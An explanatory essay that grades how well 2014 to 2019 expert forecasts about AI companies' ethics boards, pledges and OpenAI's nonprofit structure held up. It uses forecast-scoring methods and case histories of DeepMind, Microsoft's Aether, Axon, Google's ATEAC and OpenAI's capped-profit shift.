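# How well expert predictions about AI industry self-governance held up

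## How to check a forecast about a company's conduct

Self-governance by AI companies means the rules, bodies and promises they adopt without any law requiring them to. An ethics board is a group a company sets up to advise on, or decide, the ethical questions its work raises. Google, Microsoft and IBM all have internal boards and review processes of this kind, according to *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025). Published principles set out what a company thinks its AI should and should not do. A publication norm is a shared expectation about which research results, code and models researchers make public, and when. A pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a public promise that no law enforces, such as one not to build weapons. A company's structure can also limit its conduct. When OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit laboratory, created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it capped Microsoft's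 profits from the venture at 100 times the initial investment, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. Since 2023, the leading developers have also published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for testing their strongest models for dangerous abilities and responding to any they find.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this changes what companies do. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* takes the boards and review processes as a sign that the most committed firms have moved past "ethics washing", the use of ethical talk to improve a company's image or avert regulation without changing its conduct. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is much more critical of the frontier laboratories' safety commitments. It argues that the laboratories write the commitments, report on their own compliance with no outside check, and revise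 the terms when they like. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models once they are in use, argues that voluntary schemes produce at most "a floor that binds only the signatories", because they rest on reputation, contracts and pressure between firms.

Between about 2015 and 2021, founders of AI companies described how their own companies would behave, scholars argued over whether boards and principles would change anything, and market analysts told businesses what to expect. Pew Research Center's *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* (2021) gathered the views of 602 technologists, business and policy leaders, researchers and activists, who answered in the summer of 2020. Volunteers also made forecasts on sites such as Metaculus, where they estimate the probability of future events and build up track records. These sites combine the estimates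 into a crowd forecast.

Enough time has passed to check much of what they wrote. Doing it fairly takes more care than one might expect.

### Forecasts, promises, warnings and recommendations

Much of what people wrote about AI ethics in those years sounds like prediction and isn't. Take four invented sentences about one ethics board:

- "The board should have the power to stop a product." This is a recommendation, and no later event can make it true or false.
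- "Without that power, the company will ignore the board." This is a warning. If the company grants the power, the warning goes untested.
- "We will give the board that power." This is a promise.
- "The board will never stop a product." Only this one is a plain forecast, and a single stopped product would refute it.

Promises are the hardest statements to check because they are worded like forecasts. A founder who writes "we will" may be fairly sure the company will follow through, or may privately put the odds at 60% and be trying to bind the company or recruit people. If the company later does something else, the founder has broken a promise but has not necessarily made a bad prediction. A grader can still treat a promise as a forecast of the company's conduct, and sometimes there is nothing better to use, but the grader has to say so.

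OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains both a promise and a forecast. The company promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It also forecast its own behaviour on publishing research: "we expect that safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". When a forecast like this comes true, it deserves less credit than an outsider's, because the company could make it come true by publishing less.

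### From a sentence to a checkable claim

Most old forecasts are too vague to score. Luke Muehlhauser found this problem when he looked for track records of predictions ten or more years ahead. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) compares a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 with a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Anyone can score the first, but the second doesn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast must be.

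Predictions about companies tend to be of the 1964 kind. Suppose a critic writes in January 2019 that a company's new ethics board "will be toothless". The critic might mean that the board has no formal power, that it never uses the power it has, or that the company ignores its advice. To check the prediction, someone has to choose a reading the critic would accept and supply three things.

The forecast needs an event, a deadline and a resolution rule for deciding whether it came true. The event is that the company will not cancel, delay or change any product on the board's advice, and the deadline might be 31 December 2021. Under one possible rule, the forecast fails if the company, a board member speaking on the record or a major news organisation documents a product that was cancelled, delayed or changed on the board's advice. It comes true if nobody does, provided the board published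 enough about its work for a case to show up. If the board published nothing, the verdict is "cannot tell". If the company dissolves the board early, the grader judges by the record up to that day. This rule still leaves gaps, such as whether a reworded help page counts as a changed product, and a careful grader would add a line about those.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* call for much the same: defined terms, explicit dates, rules for edge cases and a fallback in case the named source disappears. They also recommend the "clairvoyance test", which they associate with the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant who can see the future but cannot read the question writer's mind could give a definite answer. "Will the board be toothless?" fails. For such cases, Metaculus suggests asking several narrow questions that together address the broad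 one.

Resolution rules can give the wrong answer even when they are precise. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, an article by the research group Rethink Priorities, describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It did, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came, so the question resolved as "no". Loose rules can leave the outcome open to interpretation. Rethink Priorities also describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat that ended with an arbiter deciding what "regularly" selling something means.

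The weak point in checking a forecast about a company's conduct is usually the source of the evidence. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, but could use only what the companies had publicly disclosed, so a company that keeps a promise quietly can look the same as one that ignores it. Wang and colleagues want companies to disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

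It is too late to ask the critics of 2018 for more precise wording, so the grader has to write the grading rule already knowing what happened, and may be tempted to choose one that gives the verdict they prefer. Muehlhauser offers a partial solution, which is that a vague forecast can still be graded safely if every reasonable reading of it gives the same answer. If the readings give different answers, the forecast should be graded as unclear.

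The direction and timing of a forecast need separate grades. If a critic predicts that a company will abolish its board within a year, and the company does so after twenty months, the critic was right about the change but wrong about the deadline. A single grade of "right" or "wrong" would omit one of those facts. The State of AI Report is an annual review of the field whose authors have published and graded their own predictions since 2018. Its 2018 edition predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within twelve months. The authors marked this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. When they reviewed all their misses, they found that the common fault was "timing, more than direction".

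Forecasters can get too much credit for predicting the right direction, though. Every board ends eventually, and most companies will drop a principle at some point, so a forecast that a board will "not last" means little without a deadline. The longer a forecast takes to come true, the less credit the forecaster should get.

### Ten promises

Forecasts that include a probability can be checked in more detail. Suppose AI companies make ten promises and keep two, so the base rate (how often something has happened in comparable cases) is 20%. Suppose also that four people had each given, in advance, a probability that the companies would keep each promise.

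The usual way to grade them is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a kept promise and 0 for a broken one:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the forecast probability that promise $i$ would be kept, $y_i$ is 1 if it was kept and 0 if it was broken, and $N$ is the number of promises. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Someone who gives every promise 50% scores 0.25. If a cynic gave every promise 10%, each of the two kept promises would add (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 to the total, and each of the eight broken ones would add 0.01. The total would be 1.70, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.17.

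| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Brier score | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 90% for every promise | 0.65 | 70 points too high | None |
| Cynic | 10% for every promise | 0.17 | 10 points too low | None |
| Base-rate forecaster | 20% for every promise | 0.16 | Exact | None |
| Discerning forecaster | 70% for the two kept, 10% for the other eight | 0.026 | Too cautious at both ends | Complete |

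Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the things they give a 70% chance will happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. A forecaster can do well on one and poorly on the other. The base-rate forecaster in the table is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one promise from another. The discerning forecaster is a little miscalibrated, having given 70% to things that always happened and 10% to things that never did, but still has by far the best score.

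*Forecast verification*, a reference site by meteorologists, splits the Brier score into a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for telling the cases apart, plus a constant that depends only on the base rate. With two promises kept out of ten, the constant is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The cynic has a calibration penalty of 0.01 and no credit, for a score of 0.17. The believer has a penalty of 0.49 and no credit, for a score of 0.65. The discerning forecaster has a penalty of 0.026 and a credit of 0.16, which cancels the constant and leaves a score of 0.026.

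A blanket cynic can therefore score well without being able to tell which promises companies will keep. The cynic scored 0.17 against the believer's 0.65 because the cynic was right that companies would break most of these promises. But the cynic's forecasts couldn't have helped anyone decide which of the ten to rely on. If the companies had kept eight promises and broken two, the cynic and the believer would have swapped scores.

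Weather forecasters argued about how to score forecasts of rare events in the 1880s. In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, reported that 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts of tornado or no tornado had been correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct on 98.2% of occasions (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Yet Finley's forecasts did contain information. He forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes and gave false alarms on only 72 of the 2,752 occasions without one. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a measure that reflects this, the share of tornadoes forecast minus the share of tornado-free occasions with a false alarm. Finley's forecasts score 0.52 on this measure, while always forecasting "no tornado" scores zero.

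There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these results to AI companies. First, ten cases are very few. If the companies had kept just one of the eight promises they broke, the cynic's score would have gone from 0.17 to 0.25, no better than saying 50% throughout. Second, the base-rate forecaster has an unfair advantage, because the 20% figure comes from the outcomes themselves. Someone writing in 2018 would have had to guess it from whatever seemed comparable, perhaps the record of voluntary codes in other industries.

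The larger difficulty is that most forecasts of the period gave no probability. Scholars wrote "likely" or "will", and the State of AI Report's public verdicts are hit, partial or miss. Even a percentage may be a share of respondents rather than a probability. In the Pew canvassing, 68% of respondents said that most AI systems would not employ ethical principles focused mainly on the public good by 2030. Pew Research Center itself called the sample nonscientific, and respondents who were barely persuaded gave the same answer as those who were certain. Without stated confidence, a reader cannot detect the overconfidence Tetlock found among political experts, who, he told Knowledge at Wharton, were 90% confident of things that happened about 70% of the time. Calibration in the strict sense is therefore measurable for only a few forecasts about AI self-governance, nearly all of them from forecasting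 platforms. For the rest, a reader can check direction and timing, and whether the forecaster expected different things of different promises.

### Distortions in looking back

Hindsight makes outcomes look more predictable than they were. In 2019 OpenAI was nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Our principles*, "Obviously in retrospect that was a misplaced worry" (Altman, 2026). The worry may have been misplaced, but that wasn't obvious to the company in 2019, when it was unsure what the effects on society would be. The best protection against hindsight is to reread the original text and ask what its author could have known at the time.

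The forecasts people remember are also a biased sample. Muehlhauser noticed that writers who think long-range forecasting works tend to list predictions that came true, while writers who think it hopeless list embarrassing failures. Holden Karnofsky tried to avoid this bias when he commissioned the study of old predictions described in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. The study covered Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, chosen partly because their fame did not depend on having been right about the future. Forecasts about AI ethics boards are open to the same bias, because people keep quoting a critic who predicted a famous collapse but not one who wrongly predicted the collapse of a board that survived.

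Many forecasts were also never recorded. An employee who doubted a pledge had good reasons to keep quiet, and someone who expected a board to do its job had little reason to say so publicly. The surviving texts probably overrepresent people with strong views and a platform, but we don't know by how much.

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Metaculus asks its question writers to avoid harmful cases of this, where the published forecast could itself cause or prevent the event. Predictions about companies seem especially likely to have this effect, because the company can read them. A widely shared article calling a board powerless might shame the company into giving it real powers, which would make the critic look wrong after doing some good. The article might instead persuade board members to resign, and the critic would then look right partly because of the article.

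Finally, some promises are too vague to break. OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a rival depends on who counts as "value-aligned". The company left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" and gave only a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. An outsider would struggle to show that this condition had ever been met. Exit clauses also make promises hard to break. In 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it may adjust its own requirements in some circumstances. Fortune (2025) quoted the critic Gary Marcus, who took this to mean that nothing the company says about safety is "carved in stone". If OpenAI loosens a safeguard under that clause, it has still kept to its framework. A forecast that it would break the framework has then failed, even if the forecaster was right to expect weaker safeguards. A grader should therefore record both whether the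 company broke a promise and whether it rewrote the promise first.

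## Ethics boards and internal ethics teams, 2014 to 2019

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, and news reports said that DeepMind had insisted on an ethics board as part of the deal. Over the next five years Microsoft, Google and Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, all set up groups to advise them on AI. Commentators mostly argued about how much power these groups had. Skeptics expected companies to ignore or close any board that could only advise, and many wanted boards that could veto company decisions.

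Enough of these bodies have now ended to test that idea. In April 2023 Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board*, divided the design of a board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions (and whether they bind the company), and its resources. They warned that an ethics board usually can't force a company's directors to do anything, so much depends on whether the directors care about risk. The features that matter most for the doubters' argument are whether a body could block a decision, whether it had money the company didn't control, and whether it could publish its views.

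### DeepMind's board and its bid for autonomy

Early reactions to the DeepMind board were hopeful. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, praised Google's decision. In an article excerpted in Afflictor's *An Ethics Board Will Have The Authority*, Jason Inofuentes of the technology site Ars Technica expected the board to determine how Google could use AI research.

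Two professional ethicists, Lin and Selinger (2014), were more careful. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, they noted that DeepMind had reportedly "pushed" for the board, which implied that Google was reluctant. They wondered how long the arrangement would last and whether Google had agreed to it as window-dressing, but they made no forecast and set no deadline. They also described a trade-off that comes up in nearly every later case: insiders see confidential information and are listened to by management, while outsiders can speak freely because their jobs aren't at stake. Still, they called themselves "natural skeptics" who were encouraged by the news, and said that in their experience organisations that consult ethicists tend to care about the answers.

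Google and DeepMind never published the board's membership, and its powers stayed secret for five years. Hodson described those powers in *DeepMind and Google* in March 2019, based on interviews with 25 people, most of them anonymous. Before the sale, the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It gave the ethics board control of the core technology for any artificial general intelligence (AI that can do intellectual tasks as well as a person) that DeepMind created. All three DeepMind founders reportedly sat on the board. On paper, the board had considerable power, because it could have kept this technology from Google. But the technology didn't exist yet, so the board had little to decide in the meantime. Hodson thought that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had other leverage over Google anyway, because his researchers were loyal to him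 and brought good publicity.

A second DeepMind panel had work to do much sooner. In 2016 DeepMind began building Streams, an app that warns doctors when a patient is getting worse. Co-founder Mustafa Suleyman set up an Independent Review Panel of outsiders to oversee the health business, and promised that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". One panel member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017. According to Hodson's sources, Bracken thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight, and Suleyman had scoffed at a request to give members the powers of non-executive directors. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, argued that the panel was a more radical form of governance than Bracken had expected, because members owed DeepMind no confidentiality and could speak freely in public.

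The panel's ability to speak in public didn't help when Google decided to absorb DeepMind's health division. Google announced the move in November 2018, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Google then closed the panel. MIT Technology Review's *Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears* described DeepMind as weakening its repeated promise not to share data with its parent. DeepMind replied that contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent, and that the change did not let Google use patient data in other products. DeepMind may have kept its literal promise, but the move ended the separation from Google that had made the promise believable.

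Hodson asked whether Google would apply the same logic to the rest of DeepMind, and it later did. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure like those that nonprofits use, and that Google had ended the talks. The Verge pointed out that the report left the status of the 2014 board unclear. A different body, the Advanced Technology Review Council, would oversee DeepMind's future work, and senior Google executives held most of its seats. DeepMind said only that it had "explored different structures" over the years and still had operational autonomy. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023.

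No public record shows the 2014 board blocking or changing anything. One of the concerns behind the sale arose again in 2026, when Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary published that year, describes Turner's account of trying and failing to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. According to the commentary, Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that nothing like this would happen.

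### Two advisory bodies that lasted

The Partnership on AI has never had power over its members, and it has outlived most of the other bodies of its time. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM announced it in September 2016, with Suleyman and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz as interim co-chairs, according to the encyclopedia entry *Partnership on AI*. The founders wanted to develop best practices, explain AI to the public and give companies and outsiders a place to talk. One list of directors published by the Partnership includes civil society members from the American Civil Liberties Union, the research institute PolicyLink and the MacArthur Foundation, as well as people from seven technology companies.

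Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined the Partnership on AI in 2019 with higher hopes. In *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, the group said it looked forward to helping "create and enforce accountability mechanisms". It also warned that ethical principles could only be a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow.

Access Now left the Partnership on AI on 13 October 2020, after about a year as a member. It wrote in its resignation letter that it had not found that the Partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on face recognition that enables mass surveillance, and accepted that the Partnership's publications could never match that position. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* noted that the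 Partnership had published an educational resource on face recognition earlier that year but had not backed the proposed ban.

This is good evidence of what one member saw, but weaker evidence about the Partnership on AI as a whole. Access Now wanted red lines, and a forum whose members include the companies selling the technology was unlikely to draw them. The Partnership continued, with 126 partner organisations in 2024, and in October 2025 it announced a new expert council to support its "excellence and independence". In its *Annual Report 2025*, the organisation credits itself with advancing the safety and responsibility of AI systems that year, a claim outsiders could not easily check.

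Microsoft's Aether committee also only advises, but it is much closer to the company's decisions. Horvitz and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, founded it in 2016 to bring together the company's experts in technology, ethics, law and policy. *Microsoft is turning down some sales over AI ethics* (Boyle, 2018) quoted Horvitz as telling a conference in April 2018 that "this committee has teeth". He said that "significant sales have been cut off" and that other contracts now had written limits, such as a ban on using the technology for face recognition.

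*Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's own website, explains how the reviews work. In 2017 a working group wrote three tests for a "sensitive use". An AI product needs special review if its use or misuse has a significant chance of:

- causing serious physical or psychological injury
- affecting someone's legal position or life opportunities, such as their access to credit, housing or a job
- restricting human rights

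Staff send any project that meets one of these tests to a review committee before deployment. The committee looks at earlier cases and writes guidance for the product team. When Aether ran the process, the hardest cases went to the full committee and then to Microsoft's senior leaders, along with options and trade-offs. In 2019 Microsoft moved the reviews into a permanent Office of Responsible AI, which Aether had helped create. Aether went back to advising on new problems, and later studied early versions of GPT-4 and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot months before their general release.

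Microsoft said in *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) that its Sensitive Uses team was still advising on higher-risk projects, with many new cases in healthcare and science. All this evidence is limited because it comes from Microsoft itself. Smith gave one concrete example in April 2019, when he said the company had refused to sell face recognition to a California police agency that wanted to use it in officers' cars and body cameras. For most of the other cases, outsiders have no customer, date or contract to look up, and they cannot tell how many sensitive projects Microsoft approved.

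### Axon's board, which changed a decision and then resigned

Axon offers the best test of whether an ethics board had any effect, because the board's members published their advice. The company set up its AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board in April 2018 with outside experts on policing, civil liberties and technology, who could only advise. Dozens of civil rights groups immediately wrote to the board asking it to rule out real-time face recognition on police body cameras, which they argued would be unethical in any circumstances.

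In June 2019 Axon's ethics board, which had only an advisory role, published its first report. It concluded that face recognition was not yet reliable enough to justify putting it on body cameras, and pointed to worse accuracy for women and people of colour. Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, accepted the advice and said it would not sell face-matching products for its body cameras at that time, although some of its customers might have bought them.

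It is harder to say how much credit the board deserves. Axon wasn't selling face matching in 2019, so it gave up a plan but no income. It might have waited anyway, since the technology was unreliable and the publicity would have been bad. But Axon had chosen to ask the question before it had any sales to lose, and had publicly committed to the answer.

In 2022, however, Axon went against its board's advice. A majority of the board had voted against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Shortly afterwards, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. It had not consulted the board about using them in schools. Nine of the eleven members resigned, as Schuett and colleagues recount, and Axon paused the project within days. The resignations and the public criticism probably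 had more effect than the vote. But the resignations also ended the board, so its members could not apply that pressure again.

Axon replaced the board late in 2022 with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which comments on a limited number of products "through a racial equity and ethics lens". In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Barry Friedman, a law professor and one of those who had resigned from the old board, told the Associated Press that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate or outside vetting. The board's advice had held for about six years, and the trial did not break Axon's 2019 commitment, which covered only the state of the technology "at this time".

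### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC). Its eight members were to meet four times that year to discuss issues such as face recognition, biased algorithms and military work (Piper 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). Google gave the council no power to stop a project.

Google had invited Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, to join the council, and nearly 2,500 employees signed a petition to remove her because of her views on immigrants and on gay and transgender people. Critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, resigned from the council on 30 March. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google closed the council, saying it "can't function as we wanted", as Becker's Hospital Review's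 *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board* reported.

Piper (2019), in *Google’s brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart*, wrote that Google's AI ethics council had no real way to deal with the ethical questions the company faced, and that its design suggested Google was treating ethics as a public relations problem. On 3 April, The Verge's *The problem with AI ethics* asked whether such boards were helping anyone. Piper was right that the council was falling apart, but this was already happening when she wrote. Nobody can test her claim that it would have been useless, because the council never met.

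The same goes for several experts who gave their views afterwards in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University thought four meetings a year were unlikely to change the direction of research or products. That seems sensible, but it will never be tested on this council. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research centre that studies the social effects of AI, and Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness both said that such a group needed real authority. Selinger, who had been hopeful about the DeepMind board in 2014, now wanted "clear and robust institutional powers" as well as accountability for the board itself. Lin, his co-author in 2014, told Google to try again with more trained ethicists.

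Adam Greenfield, a writer on technology, made the boldest claim, saying he couldn't imagine the advice of any such panel, "however it may be constituted", blocking what the market demanded. Less than three months later, Axon accepted its board's advice on face recognition. Greenfield could answer that demand for the product was not yet strong, and Axon's trial in Edmonton somewhat supports this. But if every case where a company listens to its board is taken as evidence of weak demand, nothing could prove his claim wrong.

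Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had agreed to serve on Google's council, told KQED in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* that she hoped Google had really wanted to work through hard problems and would find another way to do it. Google had promised to "find different ways of getting outside opinions", but a single consultation with one outsider would satisfy that promise.

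### Teams on the payroll

In December 2018 the AI Now Institute judged that internal governance at most technology companies was failing to hold anyone accountable for AI systems. It called for outside ethics boards, seats for ordinary employees on boards of directors, and independent monitoring. After ATEAC ended, Anna Lauren Hoffmann of the University of Washington made a similar argument, telling MIT Technology Review that Google should look inward and give more power to employees willing to stand up for vulnerable groups.

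Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team together. In late 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying. Google said it was accepting her resignation, while Gebru says Google fired her. In February 2021, Google fired Mitchell, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The paper came out the following month and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models.

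The dispute was over the right to publish. Gebru and Mitchell had no veto over products and hadn't asked for one. A company can fire critics it employs and review their papers before publication. Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs, while the Axon board members who resigned gave up unpaid or part-time roles.

Other companies closed or broke up teams for more ordinary reasons. DeepMind started an ethics research unit in 2017, and its leaders wrote in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017) that technologists "must take responsibility" for the social effects of their work. Such units were easy to staff when AI was mostly research, but had to compete for people once products became urgent. Microsoft laid off the last members of its ethics and society team in March 2023, during a rush to put OpenAI's models into its products, but kept its Office of Responsible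 AI. Meta split up its Responsible AI team that November and moved most of its people to generative AI. Both companies said the work would continue elsewhere, and Microsoft did continue its formal reviews.

### Whether formal powers made a difference

Meta's Oversight Board is a useful comparison because it has much stronger powers than any of the others. It rules on whether posts should stay on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta has agreed to be bound by its rulings. The board publishes these rulings, many of which have overturned Meta's decisions. Meta funds the board through a separate trust.

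| Body | Power to block | Money the company didn't control | Right to publish | How long it lasted | Known effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind ethics board | Over future general AI only | None known | None known | From 2014; status unclear by 2021 | None |
| DeepMind Health panel | No | No | Yes | 2016 to about 2018 | Could not stop the move to Google |
| Partnership on AI | No | Some, from foundations | Yes | 2016 to now | None that Access Now could see |
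| Aether | No, it advises leaders | No | No | 2016 to now | Refused or limited sales, by Microsoft's account |
| Axon's first board | No | No | Yes | 2018 to 2022 | Face matching held back in 2019 |
| ATEAC | No | No | Never settled | Nine days | None |
| Google's Ethical AI leads | No | No | With Google's approval | Forced out by early 2021 | Unclear |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Yes, over single posts | Yes, through a trust Meta funded | Yes | 2020 to now | Many posts restored or removed |

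The power to block company decisions doesn't predict how long these bodies lasted. DeepMind's board had the most power on paper and faded from view, while the Partnership and Aether have operated for ten years without a veto. Bodies without that power may even last longer, because a company has little reason to close a body that can't get in its way. A board's survival is therefore poor evidence that it is effective.

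Formal power is a better predictor of whether a body changed anything, but only within the area that the power covers. Meta has to follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but it didn't have to consult the board in January 2025, when it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily. Similarly, DeepMind's board had authority over a future technology but not over the health business that Google took over in 2018.

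The right to publish partly explains what happened at Axon. The company would have found it awkward to reject a public report by experts it had chosen, and when it ignored the board in 2022, the public found out. But the Partnership and DeepMind's health panel could also publish, and they achieved much less. The effect of independent funding is almost impossible to test because companies paid for nearly all of these bodies.

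Timing seems to matter at least as much as any of the three. Microsoft sends sensitive projects to review before deployment, and Axon asked about face recognition before it had a product, so each company could accept the advice without giving up much. But Google told DeepMind's hospitals about the health merger when it was nearly done, and Axon's board learned of the plan for schools too late to change it. These cases would also fit if companies listen when they have little to lose, whatever the procedure. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need an example of a company dropping something valuable at a late stage because a board objected. Microsoft's lost sales might be one, but the company hasn't published enough about them to say.

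The table below grades the main expectations by the rules for vague forecasts, with separate verdicts on direction and timing.

| Who and when | What they expected | What happened | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inofuentes, 2014 | DeepMind's board would determine how Google could use AI research | No known ruling; a council made up mostly of Google executives had oversight by 2021 | Wrong | No deadline given |
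| Lin and Selinger, 2014 | Doubted that the arrangement would last | The board's status was unclear by 2021 | Right, but put as a question | No deadline; about seven years |
| Horvitz, April 2018 | Aether had "teeth" | Reviews became permanent and were still running in 2025 | Supported by Microsoft's account alone | No deadline given |
| Access Now, 2019 | The Partnership would help enforce accountability | Access Now left, having seen no change in member companies | Wrong, by its own account | Clear within about a year |
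| Piper, April 2019 | ATEAC could not deal with Google's ethical questions | Google closed it before it met | Untested | Untested |
| Greenfield, April 2019 | No advisory panel would stand in the way of the market | Axon held back face matching in 2019, then joined a trial of it in 2025 | Wrong at first, closer to right later | Contradicted within three months |

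## OpenAI's promise of nonprofit control, 2015 to 2019

Most ethics boards in these years could only advise. OpenAI, founded in 2015 by Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others, gave its board legal control of the whole organisation. If formal power makes a board effective, OpenAI's board should have done better than any of the ethics boards.

### What the founders announced and what they wrote to each other

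On 11 December 2015, OpenAI's founders announced a nonprofit that would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (quoted in Conn, *OpenAI Announced*, 2015). They reasoned that researchers without financial obligations could concentrate on doing good.

Their private plans were less settled. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages released through a later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. In May 2015 Altman suggested to Musk that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world while the staff got "startup-like compensation if it works". Three weeks before the announcement, Musk thought it "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (an ordinary company alongside a charity). He also wanted to announce $1 billion in funding and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't give. He eventually gave about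 $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

By 2017 the founders had concluded that donations wouldn't be enough. OpenAI (2024) says its research convinced it early that year that computing would require billions of dollars. In July, Sutskever estimated that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". Nine days later Brockman sent Musk a schedule: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit from 2018, and a government project at an unknown later date.

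In September 2017, Musk asked how to turn the nonprofit into a "B-corp or C-corp or something" that was still essentially philanthropic, according to call notes OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). A B-corp here is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The talks broke down over control. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control. Sutskever and Brockman told him in an email that this gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and predicted that he would keep that control whatever he intended at the time. In the same email, they told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay. The next day, Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

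Brockman was more doubtful in his private journal that November. He didn't want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". OpenAI says he was weighing terms from Musk that he and Sutskever never accepted, so he never told the lie he worried about. In another entry that year he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that he testified his stake was by then worth almost $30 billion.

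Anyone forecasting OpenAI's structure in 2017 would have been much more accurate relying on these messages than on the public announcement. Brockman's schedule was only about a year too early.

### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a partnership that would employ most of the staff and could take money from investors. OpenAI explained publicly that it needed to raise billions and that no existing legal structure struck the right balance. The draft Altman sent Musk five days earlier was blunter: "We haven't been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit". Fortune (2025) explained that Microsoft and other backers wanted a return on their billions.

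OpenAI set up four protections for its mission:

- The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, whose first legal duty was to OpenAI's Charter and not to its investors.
- Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time.
- Directors with a stake could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including on payouts.
- Each investor agreed to a maximum return, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit.

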